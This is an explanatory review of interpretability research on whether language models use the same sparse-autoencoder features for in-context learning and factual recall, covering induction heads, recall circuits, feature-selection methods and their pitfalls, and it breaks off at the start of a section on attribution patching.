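# Whether in-context learning and factual recall use the same internal features in language models

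## In-context learning, factual recall and the features inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. It can draw on information in the prompt and on information stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. *In-context learning* is using a pattern, rule or mapping contained in the prompt, without changing the weights. *Factual recall* is producing a fact that training stored in the weights, such as the country a city is in.

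Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested a model on both in-context learning and factual recall. One prompt gives examples of an arbitrary code in which lines containing "produce" and "smell" are labelled "find", and lines containing "names" and "drop" are labelled "our". The model then gets a jumble of words ending in "force smell produce", and the right answer is "find". The researchers drew the words at random, so the answer can only be worked out from the examples. Another prompt reads "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and the right continuation is "France". This prompt contains no mapping to follow, so the link between Paris and France has to come from training.

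A language model uses the same weights to follow a rule shown by examples in the prompt and to recall a fact stored during training. It is an open question whether it also uses the same internal parts for both tasks or separate parts for each. If the parts were separate, an engineer could in principle correct a stored fact without harming the model's ability to follow examples.

The two prompts differ in where the answer comes from. However, the model still uses its trained weights on the word-code prompt, as it does on every prompt, and it still has to process the word "Paris" in the Paris prompt. The two computations must therefore overlap to some extent, and the dispute is about how much and at what level of detail.

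### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("windowpane" may become "window", "p" and "ane"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position and leaves what is already there in place, so the vector works as a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

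$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention sublayer and $m$ that of the MLP sublayer (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer).

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then brings over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. Only attention moves information between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

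A property of the text, such as the current word naming a city, can correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares each such direction to a slider that heads and MLPs move up or down. The slider's position represents the strength of the property on that token.

### The standard account of in-context learning

The best-known mechanism for using the prompt is the induction head, which completes the sequence A, B … A with B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in models with two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then argued that they matter in models of every size.

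Two heads in different layers work together to copy "sat" after the second "cat". The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at "sat" now contains information about "cat". The later head, working at the second "cat", attends to the position with that information and copies "sat" forward. A single layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "sat" and the second "cat" start out with no information in common.

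Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and if its output raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model cannot predict the repetition from common word pairs memorised in training.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads form just as the models get sharply better at using context. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but they acknowledged that their evidence for large models with MLPs was correlational.

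They also measured in-context learning in an unusual way, by comparing the model's loss (its penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Most researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, or few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that the choice of measure affects which heads appear to matter. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives an illustration from earlier work, in which a model can produce antonyms when the function vector for "antonym" is inserted into a prompt with no examples. Across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters,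 Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot learning more than removing induction heads, in all three model designs it compares.

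In-context copying depends on MLPs as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in eight small open models, removing the MLP next to the top induction head hurt in-context copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest, Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Induction heads remain the clearest example of an in-context mechanism, but a search for in-context features limited to them would miss a good deal.

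### The standard account of factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They disturbed the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, then restored individual parts of the model's internal computation to see which ones recovered the right answer. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output memorised properties of it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt.

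Geva and colleagues used GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J to work out the steps between a stored fact and the model's answer. One example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" with many attributes of the company. When Geva and colleagues read such vectors as lists of 50 words, nearly half the words were plausible attributes of the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, and cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
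2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers, working at the last position, extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

The extraction step involves selection, because just before it the right attribute ranked on average around 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's vector. Attention then brought it to the top in 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, while the MLPs did so in 31.3%. In about three in ten of these extractions by attention, the weights of a single attention head encoded the link between subject and attribute, so attention heads also store some facts.

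This account may not apply to all models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. Results for GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier findings, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is built on Qwen, so it is weak evidence for a second exception. Their methods also gave conflicting results at first. Restoring early attention in these models helped a great deal, but corrupting it did little harm. Only blocking its output entirely resolved the conflict, showing that early attention contributed more. The model families they list do not include Gemma, which Hoang and colleagues studied.

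The two accounts end with a similar step, in which an attention head at the last position retrieves information from an earlier position. An induction head retrieves a token from the prompt, while a fact-extracting head retrieves an attribute that the MLPs added in earlier layers. Researchers need a finer unit than "attention" or "the MLPs" to tell whether anything inside the model distinguishes the two processes.

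### From neurons to sparse features

Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are poor units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. The usual explanation is superposition. As Beckmann puts it, models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. If in-context learning and factual recall both used the same neuron, that would be weak evidence that they share a feature, since the neuron might have an unrelated role in each.

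A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to take a model's activations apart. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the basic design. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$ (they write it $h$), and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

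The function ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The code has many more entries than $x$, but training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. It does so by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises a code with a lot of activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one feature, also called a latent. The number $z_j$ is feature $j$'s activation strength, and column $j$ of $W_D$ is its direction in the model's activation space. All the features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary.

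The copy is never perfect, and the difference, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction error. For example, suppose an activation is (3.1, 2.0), feature A has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and feature B has direction (0, 1) and strength 2. With no bias term, the SAE rebuilds (3, 2) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0). In a real model, the error can contain information that affects the output, which a count of features would miss.

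Three SAE variants are common in this field. The ReLU SAE is the design described above. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly. A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss so that each nested portion of the dictionary, from a small core outwards, learns to reconstruct the activation on its own. Hoang and colleagues used one SAE of each kind from the SAEBench collection, each with about 65,000 features. Their Matryoshka SAE also applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens. All three were applied to the residual stream after a single layer, layer 12, of Gemma-2-2B.

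Kissane and colleagues found an SAE feature that activates on the second "black" in a text where "blackboard" has already appeared, and that promotes "board". They found hundreds like it for other tokens. Hoang and colleagues call a feature *pointer-like* if it is associated with an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying, and *value-like* if it is associated with fixed information, such as a factual attribute. The "board" feature fits neither category cleanly, because a pattern in the prompt activates it but it only ever promotes one word. An SAE's dictionary of features is also not a fixed inventory of the model's contents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists duplicated features, split features and instability between training runs among the known failures of SAEs.

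### Ablation and activation patching

That a feature is active during a task does not show that the task depends on it. To test dependence, researchers intervene.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the output changes. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers encode the activation, set the feature's entry in $z$ to zero, decode, and put the result back into the model. In the toy example, ablating feature A turns the rebuilt vector (3, 2) into (0, 2). Replacing the original (3.1, 2.0) with (0, 2) would remove both feature A and the reconstruction error. To isolate feature A's effect, researchers can either add the error back, which gives (0.1, 2.0), or compare (0, 2) with the unablated copy (3, 2). Hoang and colleagues use both methods, in different experiments. For heads, Yin and Steinhardt prefer to substitute the component's average output, because a zero can put the model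 in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Activation patching replaces part of the activation in one run with the matching part from another. Meng and colleagues use three runs: a clean one, a corrupted one with noise added to the subject, and a corrupted one in which they restore a chosen part of the activation to its clean value. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that, for a prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. As an invented example, if restoring a group of MLP layers at the last subject token raised the probability to 0.301, the *indirect effect* of those layers would be 0.301 − 0.001 = 0.300, about a third of the total. When the replacement comes from a different prompt, the procedure is called an interchange intervention. Moving the right part of the activation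 from a Tokyo prompt into the Paris prompt should make the model answer "Japan".

Ablation shows what the model loses without a part, while patching tests how much of the answer that part can supply. An ablation that does no harm is hard to interpret because another part may take over. For example, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning. Llama-2-7B could still copy a list of English words after they ablated either group, because the other group was enough.

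### Four meanings of "shared"

The claim that two capabilities share internal structure can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

To test whether two capabilities use the same features, researchers select a set of features for each from one dictionary and count how many appear in both sets. Hoang and colleagues report that no feature they selected for an in-context task also appeared in their set for city–country facts, in any of the three dictionaries. They add that this does not mean the whole dictionary divides into two regions.

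Counting shared features treats two dictionary entries as unrelated even when they point in almost the same direction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.20) have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, but as separate entries they add nothing to the overlap. There is also no guarantee that any single SAE feature matches a function vector, which *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes as a direction in activation space that represents the task.

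Two tasks can use the same attention heads, and so the same weights, without sharing any features, because one head can write many features. Several heads can also jointly write one feature. Kissane and colleagues measure each head's contribution by splitting a feature's direction into one slice per head and comparing the slices' lengths. Counting shared heads can mislead, because the result depends on the cut-off. In Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the 2% cut-off made a difference of degree look like a complete separation.

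One way to test whether two capabilities depend on the same components is to remove a component and see whether both get worse. In Llama-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues found that ablating token induction heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate, and that ablating concept induction heads did the opposite. This is much better evidence that the two tasks rely on separate components than two lists of components that don't overlap. But both are in-context tasks, so the result shows a division within in-context learning and doesn't test factual recall.

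Causal dependence can also vary independently of the other three. At layer 12, the features used for in-context learning and those used for factual recall might share no members and have no similar directions, yet both depend on a single head at layer 5. Ablating that head would then damage both abilities.

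## Choosing prompts and selecting candidate features for each capability

To find the features behind a capability, researchers need prompts that require it and a rule for selecting features from the dictionary. The features selected for a task are its candidate set. Hoang and colleagues built candidate sets for four in-context tasks and one factual task, and they used a very different selection rule for the factual task. Both the prompts and the rules limit which features a set can include.

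### The five tasks

Each in-context task has 50,000 examples, in 1,000 families of 50. The 50 prompts in a family are different queries built on the same template, set of worked examples or mapping. Hoang and colleagues kept only examples with a one-token answer that Gemma-2-2B predicted correctly.

In Literal Sequence Copying, the prompt is a string of random words in which one pattern occurs twice. The word "enlarged" follows the first "attorney impair georgia all berry". The prompt ends with the same five words, so the right answer is "enlarged". Induction heads do this kind of copying, which doesn't depend on what the words mean.

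Word Content is the code task described earlier, in which "produce" and "smell" stand for "find". It requires classification as well as copying, because the trigger words appear among distractors and the model has to give the label that goes with them. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model can't guess them from meaning, as it could with labels such as "positive" and "negative".

PrOntoQA, which Hoang and colleagues adapted from an existing set of reasoning problems, uses made-up categories in ordinary sentences. A worked example states that every "storpist" is a "stopin". The query introduces Siomdu, a new individual who is a storpist, and stops after "Every storpist is a". The task is meant to test whether the model applies a rule from the prompt, since it can't have learned this one in training. In this example, though, the prompt already contains the sentence about storpists, so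 the model could answer by copying it.

In the Token Translation task, the model sees pairs such as "chair" and "Stuhl", then must give the German for "apple". The prompt supplies the language and the format, but "Apfel" has to come from training. Hoang and colleagues call this task a hybrid, and its features can't be assigned to either capability based on the task alone.

The factual task comes from a dataset in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built to test whether researchers can separate one attribute of an entity from its others inside a model. The dataset includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, a language, a continent and other attributes. Hoang and colleagues used the country as the target and attributes such as language and continent as controls. Their examples include the Paris prompt described earlier and the same sentence about Tokyo.

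Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) designed the copying, Word Content and translation tasks in *Illusion or Algorithm?* to test whether in-context learning is more than memorisation. They tested Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes with saved copies from different points in training. The models could follow random-token patterns, which they probably had not seen in training, but did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens or the examples obscured the statistics of the pattern. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not an abstract procedure that works equally well on any symbols.

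Using random words therefore doesn't remove the influence of training. If one task uses common words and another uses rare ones, some of the difference between their features may come from word frequency. Keeping only correct answers may add to this effect, since common words probably pass this filter more often.

Niu and colleagues also studied the part of the residual stream that carries the answer. As models got better at in-context tasks during training, they came to use a common subspace (a shared group of directions) across those tasks. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to expect in-context tasks to share features. None of the six tasks was plain factual recall, so the result does not show whether recall uses the same subspace.

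### What still differs between the tasks

The source of the answer is the difference that matters, but the tasks also differ in several other ways.

| Task | Words in the prompt | Layout | Possible answers | Where the rule reads features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Random real words | One string | Any sampled word | Final token |
| Word Content | Random real words | Labelled lists | Labels set by the prompt | Final token |
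| PrOntoQA | Made-up categories | Questions and answers | A made-up category | Final token |
| Token Translation | Common words in two languages | Labelled pairs | A common word | Final token |
| RAVEL city–country | City names in ordinary English | One sentence | A country | Last token of the city's name |

A feature that tracks any of these differences can be mistaken for a feature of the capability. In the examples that Hoang and colleagues print, Token Translation prompts end with a colon after the name of a language, and PrOntoQA prompts end with a colon after an answer label. A feature for "colon before an answer" would be active on nearly all of these prompts and probably inactive on the last token of "Paris", so it would look like an in-context feature even if it had nothing to do with using the examples. Hoang and colleagues point to a feature of this general type in a larger Gemma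 model, where it is active on every token after a punctuation mark. Literal Sequence Copying is less prone to this problem because its final token is a random word that changes from family to family.

The factual prompts may also involve in-context learning. Huang and colleagues wrote some of their templates with worked examples, and some in a data format with named fields. To complete such a template, a model has to follow a layout shown in the prompt as well as recall the country. The sentence about Paris has no worked examples or named fields, but researchers should check which templates they are using before treating the whole dataset as pure recall.

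Another task from Niu and colleagues would have narrowed the gap. The prompt states that Canada and Germany have switched capitals and that Canada's is now Berlin, and the model has to give Ottawa as Germany's. "Ottawa" is not in the prompt, so the model must recall it and also follow the instruction. Prompts about made-up cities would be an even closer match. Each prompt would state which country each city is in, then ask about one of them in the RAVEL sentence. The layout, possible answers and final token would be the same as in the Paris prompt, and only the source of the answer and the familiarity of the city's name would differ.

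### Selecting in-context features by how often they are active

For the four in-context tasks, Hoang and colleagues selected features that are active on nearly every prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each prompt through the model, take the layer-12 activation at the final token, and encode it with the SAE.
2. Count a feature as active if its strength is above zero.
3. Keep the features that are active on at least 90% of all examples, or 45,000 of the 50,000.
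4. Of these, keep the features that are active on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families. That means 45 of the 50 queries in at least 900 of the 1,000 families.

Step 4 removes features that pass step 3 but depend on the wording of particular families. Suppose a feature is active on every query in 800 families and on half the queries in the other 200. It is active on 40,000 + 5,000 = 45,000 examples, so it passes step 3. But it is active on at least 45 queries in only 800 families, so it fails step 4.

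The rule doesn't compare the prompts with other text, so a feature that is active on almost every token would pass for all four tasks. The rule also doesn't account for activation strength, so a feature with a strength of 0.01 counts the same as one with a strength of 10. Because a feature can be active without the model depending on it, Hoang and colleagues then ablated their feature sets, and other researchers select features by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate each feature's contribution.

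### Selecting factual features by swapping them

For the city–country facts, Hoang and colleagues looked for features that change the answer when copied from one prompt to another. They used the RAVEL test in SAEBench, which learns a differential binary mask, an on/off choice for each feature. Karvonen and colleagues took the method of fitting such a mask to SAE features from *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). In the original RAVEL experiments, Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a linear classifier and used masks only on neurons.

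To illustrate the swap, suppose four features stand for France, Japan, being a capital, and something about language. Their strengths are (4, 0, 2, 1) at "Paris" and (0, 5, 2, 3) at "Tokyo". A mask that switches on the first two features takes their strengths from "Tokyo" and keeps the other two from "Paris", which gives (0, 5, 2, 1). The SAE decodes this mixture, and the researchers insert the result in the Paris prompt. If the mask is right, the model now puts Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

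An on/off choice has no gradient, so training starts with a soft version. Each feature $j$ has an adjustable number $m_j$, and the mixed code is

$$\tilde z = \bigl(1-\sigma(m/T)\bigr)\circ z(x) + \sigma(m/T)\circ z(x')$$

where $x$ is the Paris prompt, $x'$ is the Tokyo prompt, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $T$ falls during training, from 1 to 0.0001 in SAEBench, and makes the choice sharper. With $m_j = 0.01$, the mixture at first takes about 50.2% of feature $j$'s value from Tokyo. At the end it takes practically all of it. With $m_j = -0.01$, it ends up taking almost none.

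Training adjusts $m$ to minimise a combined loss. Adapted to SAE features, the multi-task loss of Huang and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(\text{country},\, \text{Japan}\bigr) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\text{attribute}_i,\, \text{Paris's value}\bigr) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the desired answer a lower probability after the swap. The first term rewards changing the country, the second rewards leaving the $n$ control attributes unchanged, and the third favours a small mask. Karvonen and colleagues trained their masks with two passes over 7,000 examples, half for changing the target and half for preserving the controls, and tested them on a separate 3,000. They report the temperatures and the learning rate but not $\lambda$, so it is unclear how strongly, if at all, their version favours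 a small mask.

SAEBench makes the swap only at the last token of the entity's name. Huang and colleagues chose the same position because earlier work, including that of Meng and Geva, suggested that information about an entity gathers there. If the model splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", the swap happens at "is". The RAVEL set therefore comes from the middle of the prompt, while the in-context sets come from the end.

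The difference in position matters because recall, in Geva's account, has separate steps at the city's name and at the final token. A mask at the city's name can find features for the attributes that MLPs add there, but not features involved in extracting the right attribute at the final token. Extraction is the step most like in-context copying, so if the two capabilities share features, the final token, which the RAVEL set doesn't cover, is a likely place to find them.

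A mask can also select features that control an attribute poorly. Huang and colleagues score methods on *cause*, how often a swap changes the target attribute as intended, and *isolation*, how often the other attributes stay the same. On entities held out from training, the average of the two in Llama2-7B was 48.6% for SAE features, 52.2% for a mask over plain neurons, and 60.1% for their best method, which learns new directions. Swapping the entire vector scored 40.5%. Chaudhary and Geiger used masks on four SAEs for GPT-2 Small to separate a city's country from its continent, and the SAEs struggled to match plain neurons. Karvonen and colleagues found that newer designs did better than the ReLU SAE, with Matryoshka SAEs scoring highest. Hoang and colleagues report the sizes of their masks but not their cause and isolation scores, so it is hard to tell how well the selected features control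 the country.

### Why the sets differ so much in size

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word Content | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Token Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| RAVEL city–country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

In every dictionary, the RAVEL set is more than 120 times as large as the largest in-context set. The ReLU mask includes about a fifth of the dictionary's 65,536 features. The two selection rules count different things, so these sizes are not evidence that factual recall uses thousands of features and copying uses five.

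The mask has to work for many cities at once. Moving Paris to Japan may require a France feature and a Japan feature, and moving Lima to Kenya may require two others, so the mask includes features for all the countries in the data. The 90% rule, by contrast, removes any feature that is active for only some answers, so it would exclude the France feature.

The masks also seem to contain many features that do very little. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the selected features one at a time, 5,185 of the 12,900 ReLU features, 1,661 of the 2,828 TopK features and 1,904 of the 3,654 Matryoshka features had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts. So between 40% and 59% of each set was rarely active or had little effect in the contexts they sampled. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the mask as finding the smallest subset of features that the swap needs. Any feature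 whose $m_j$ ends slightly above zero counts as selected, and optimization does little to raise or lower $m_j$ for a feature that barely influences the answer.

Among the in-context tasks, PrOntoQA has the largest feature set in all three dictionaries and Literal Sequence Copying the smallest. The 90% rule may be selecting features that respond to layout, since PrOntoQA has the most fixed wording and Literal Sequence Copying has almost none. The difference could also arise because PrOntoQA is a more demanding task. The counts can't distinguish the two explanations. Hoang and colleagues also caution against comparing counts between SAE designs, whose features differ in how often they are active.

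### What each rule tends to miss

The 90% rule excludes specialised features, even when the model uses them for the capability. Suppose a dictionary splits copying into three features, one each for nouns, verbs and names, and each is active on a third of the prompts. The rule would exclude all three, even though together they cover every prompt. It would also exclude the "board" feature that Kissane and colleagues found, because that feature promotes a single word.

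The rule also misses features that matter earlier in the prompt. An induction head can copy "enlarged" only because an earlier head has marked that word, and any feature that represents the mark is active at that word rather than at the final token.

The mask excludes features that have the same strength in both prompts. In the invented example, the third feature has strength 2 at both Paris and Tokyo, so swapping it changes nothing. The effect of $m_j$ on the mixed code is proportional to $z_j(x') - z_j(x)$, which is zero when the two strengths are equal, so the swap provides no training signal for including the feature. A feature that is always on during factual recall, such as one that helps look up a city's attributes in general, could therefore be essential to the task and never enter the mask. The 90% rule selects only features that are on for almost every prompt, although their strength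 may vary. The two rules thus tend to select different features even from the same prompts, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a lack of overlap.

The mask is also less likely to select features that carry several attributes, because the loss penalises a swap that moves Paris to Japan but also makes Parisians speak Japanese. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language with any of their supervised methods, even the one they trained to leave other attributes alone. A feature that contributes to both "France" and "French" may be important for recall, yet the loss discourages including it. The RAVEL set is therefore best understood as the features for changing the country separately from a city's other attributes, which is narrower than the set of all features involved in producing the country.

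### When candidate features respond to vocabulary

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how far researchers can trust features selected by activity. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activity on reasoning text, in which a model works through a problem step by step, with activity on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond to words common in reasoning text, like "wait" and "let".

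They ran the experiment in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. The reasoning text was worked mathematics problems or general questions with written-out reasoning, and the ordinary text came from a large web collection. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary text divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ in each configuration. In the main experiments, these features had an average $d$ of 0.68 to 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text.

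Ma and colleagues then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature. Some versions had three tokens at the start or scattered through the text, and others had short phrases or tokens with their usual context. Although the text still contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration became significantly more active.

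The range is higher because it includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and because Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result from several kinds of insertion. With their threshold for a large effect, $d \geq 0.8$, inserting a few words was still enough for 23% to 66% of the features in the main experiments.

They ran another test on 248 of the remaining features. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, generated a hypothesis about what each feature responded to. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways that should leave the feature inactive. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the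 criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal framing such as "We are given".

The standard was strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly would probably fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their results count against calling a single feature a reasoning feature just because it is more active on reasoning text, but don't show that the models lack internal structure for reasoning.

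Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cues. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of size $a$ in one direction, plus varying content of total size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions, so that the typical size in each content direction is $b/\sqrt{n}$. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty sets any entry smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $b = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the cut-off is 0.5. Content spread over 9 directions has a typical size of 1 in each, so much of it survives. If the same total is spread over 900 directions, the typical size falls to 0.1 and almost all of the content is set to zero. The cue survives in both cases as long as $a$ is above 0.5.

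The model assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how SAEs learn, so it shows only that the effect is possible. But in-context learning fits the description well. The layout of a translation prompt stays the same while the words to translate vary, so a dictionary may represent the layout more reliably than the operation. The 90% rule is also looser than the method Ma and colleagues tested, because it doesn't compare in-context prompts with other text.

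### Checks for a candidate set

A researcher can test most of these problems directly, with the same model and dictionary:

1. **Use new prompts.** The selected features should behave the same way on families and cities that played no part in the selection. Huang and colleagues provide one split of their data for new entities and another for new templates.
2. **Remove the capability but keep the layout.** In Literal Sequence Copying, replace the first occurrence of the pattern with other random words and leave the ending alone. In the Paris prompt, replace "Paris" with a made-up name. A feature that stays just as active is not specific to the capability. It may still be necessary, however, and general-purpose features are the ones that two capabilities are most likely to share. Discarding them before counting would bias the comparison toward separation, so researchers should report the sets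 with and without them.
3. **Change the layout but keep the capability.** Niu and colleagues wrote translation pairs with arrows, while Hoang and colleagues labelled each word with its language. Features for translating from examples should be active in both versions.
4. **Plant the cues in unrelated text.** If a colon after "German" is enough to activate a feature in a news article, the feature probably tracks the layout.
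5. **Use the same rule and position for both capabilities.** The 90% rule can run on the final token of the RAVEL prompts. A mask can also work on in-context prompts, by swapping features between two Word Content prompts that give the same trigger words different labels.
6. **Vary the settings.** The sets should not change much if the threshold moves from 90% to 80% or 95%, or if the mask starts from different values or uses another $\lambda$. For a mask, the cause and isolation scores belong next to the number of features.
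7. **Test whether the features matter.** Removing the set should damage its task more than removing equally active features chosen at random. Hoang and colleagues ran this test on their in-context sets, which passed, but not on the RAVEL set.

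## Selecting features by attribution

A feature can be active on every prompt without affecting the answer, so the 90% rule that Hoang and colleagues used for in-context features may select some that have no effect on it. In the earlier toy activation, feature A has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and feature B has direction (0, 1) and strength 2. If raising the first coordinate by 1 adds only 0.1 to the logit of the right answer, while raising the second by 1 adds 0.9, then A contributes about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the logit and B about 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, six times as much, even though B is less active.

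Attribution methods select features by estimating how much each one contributes to the model's output. They work on any prompt with a right answer, so in principle one method could select candidate features for both in-context learning and factual recall.

### Measuring a feature's effect on the answer

Attribution starts from a number $m$ that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. For the Paris prompt, $m$ could be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Japan". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect of a component as the change in $m$ when that component alone takes the value it has on another prompt. For feature $j$,

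$$\mathrm{IE}_j = m(\text{clean run with } z_j \text{ replaced by } z'_j) - m(\text{clean run})$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's strength on the clean prompt, about Paris, and $z'_j$ is its strength on the corrupted prompt, about Tokyo. If $m$ is 6.0 in the clean run and the replacement lowers it to 4.5, the indirect effect is −1.5. (Meng and colleagues put clean values into a corrupted run, so in their experiments a useful component had a positive effect.) When there is no natural second prompt, Marks and colleagues set $z'_j$ to zero, and the indirect effect is then the effect of ablating the feature.

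The choice of $z'_j$ affects which features can score. The Tokyo sentence differs from the Paris sentence only in the name of the city, so a feature that responds to the words "is located in the country of" gets almost no score, for the same reason that the binary mask excludes it. Setting $z'_j$ to zero gives such a feature a score, but it also gives one to features for ordinary English grammar.

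Measuring indirect effects exactly requires running the model separately for each feature on each prompt. If 100 features are active on each of 50,000 prompts, that is 5 million runs, so researchers usually estimate the effects.

### Attribution patching

The estimate comes from treating $m$ as a function of $z_j$, with everything else in that layer fixed, and expanding it around the clean value:

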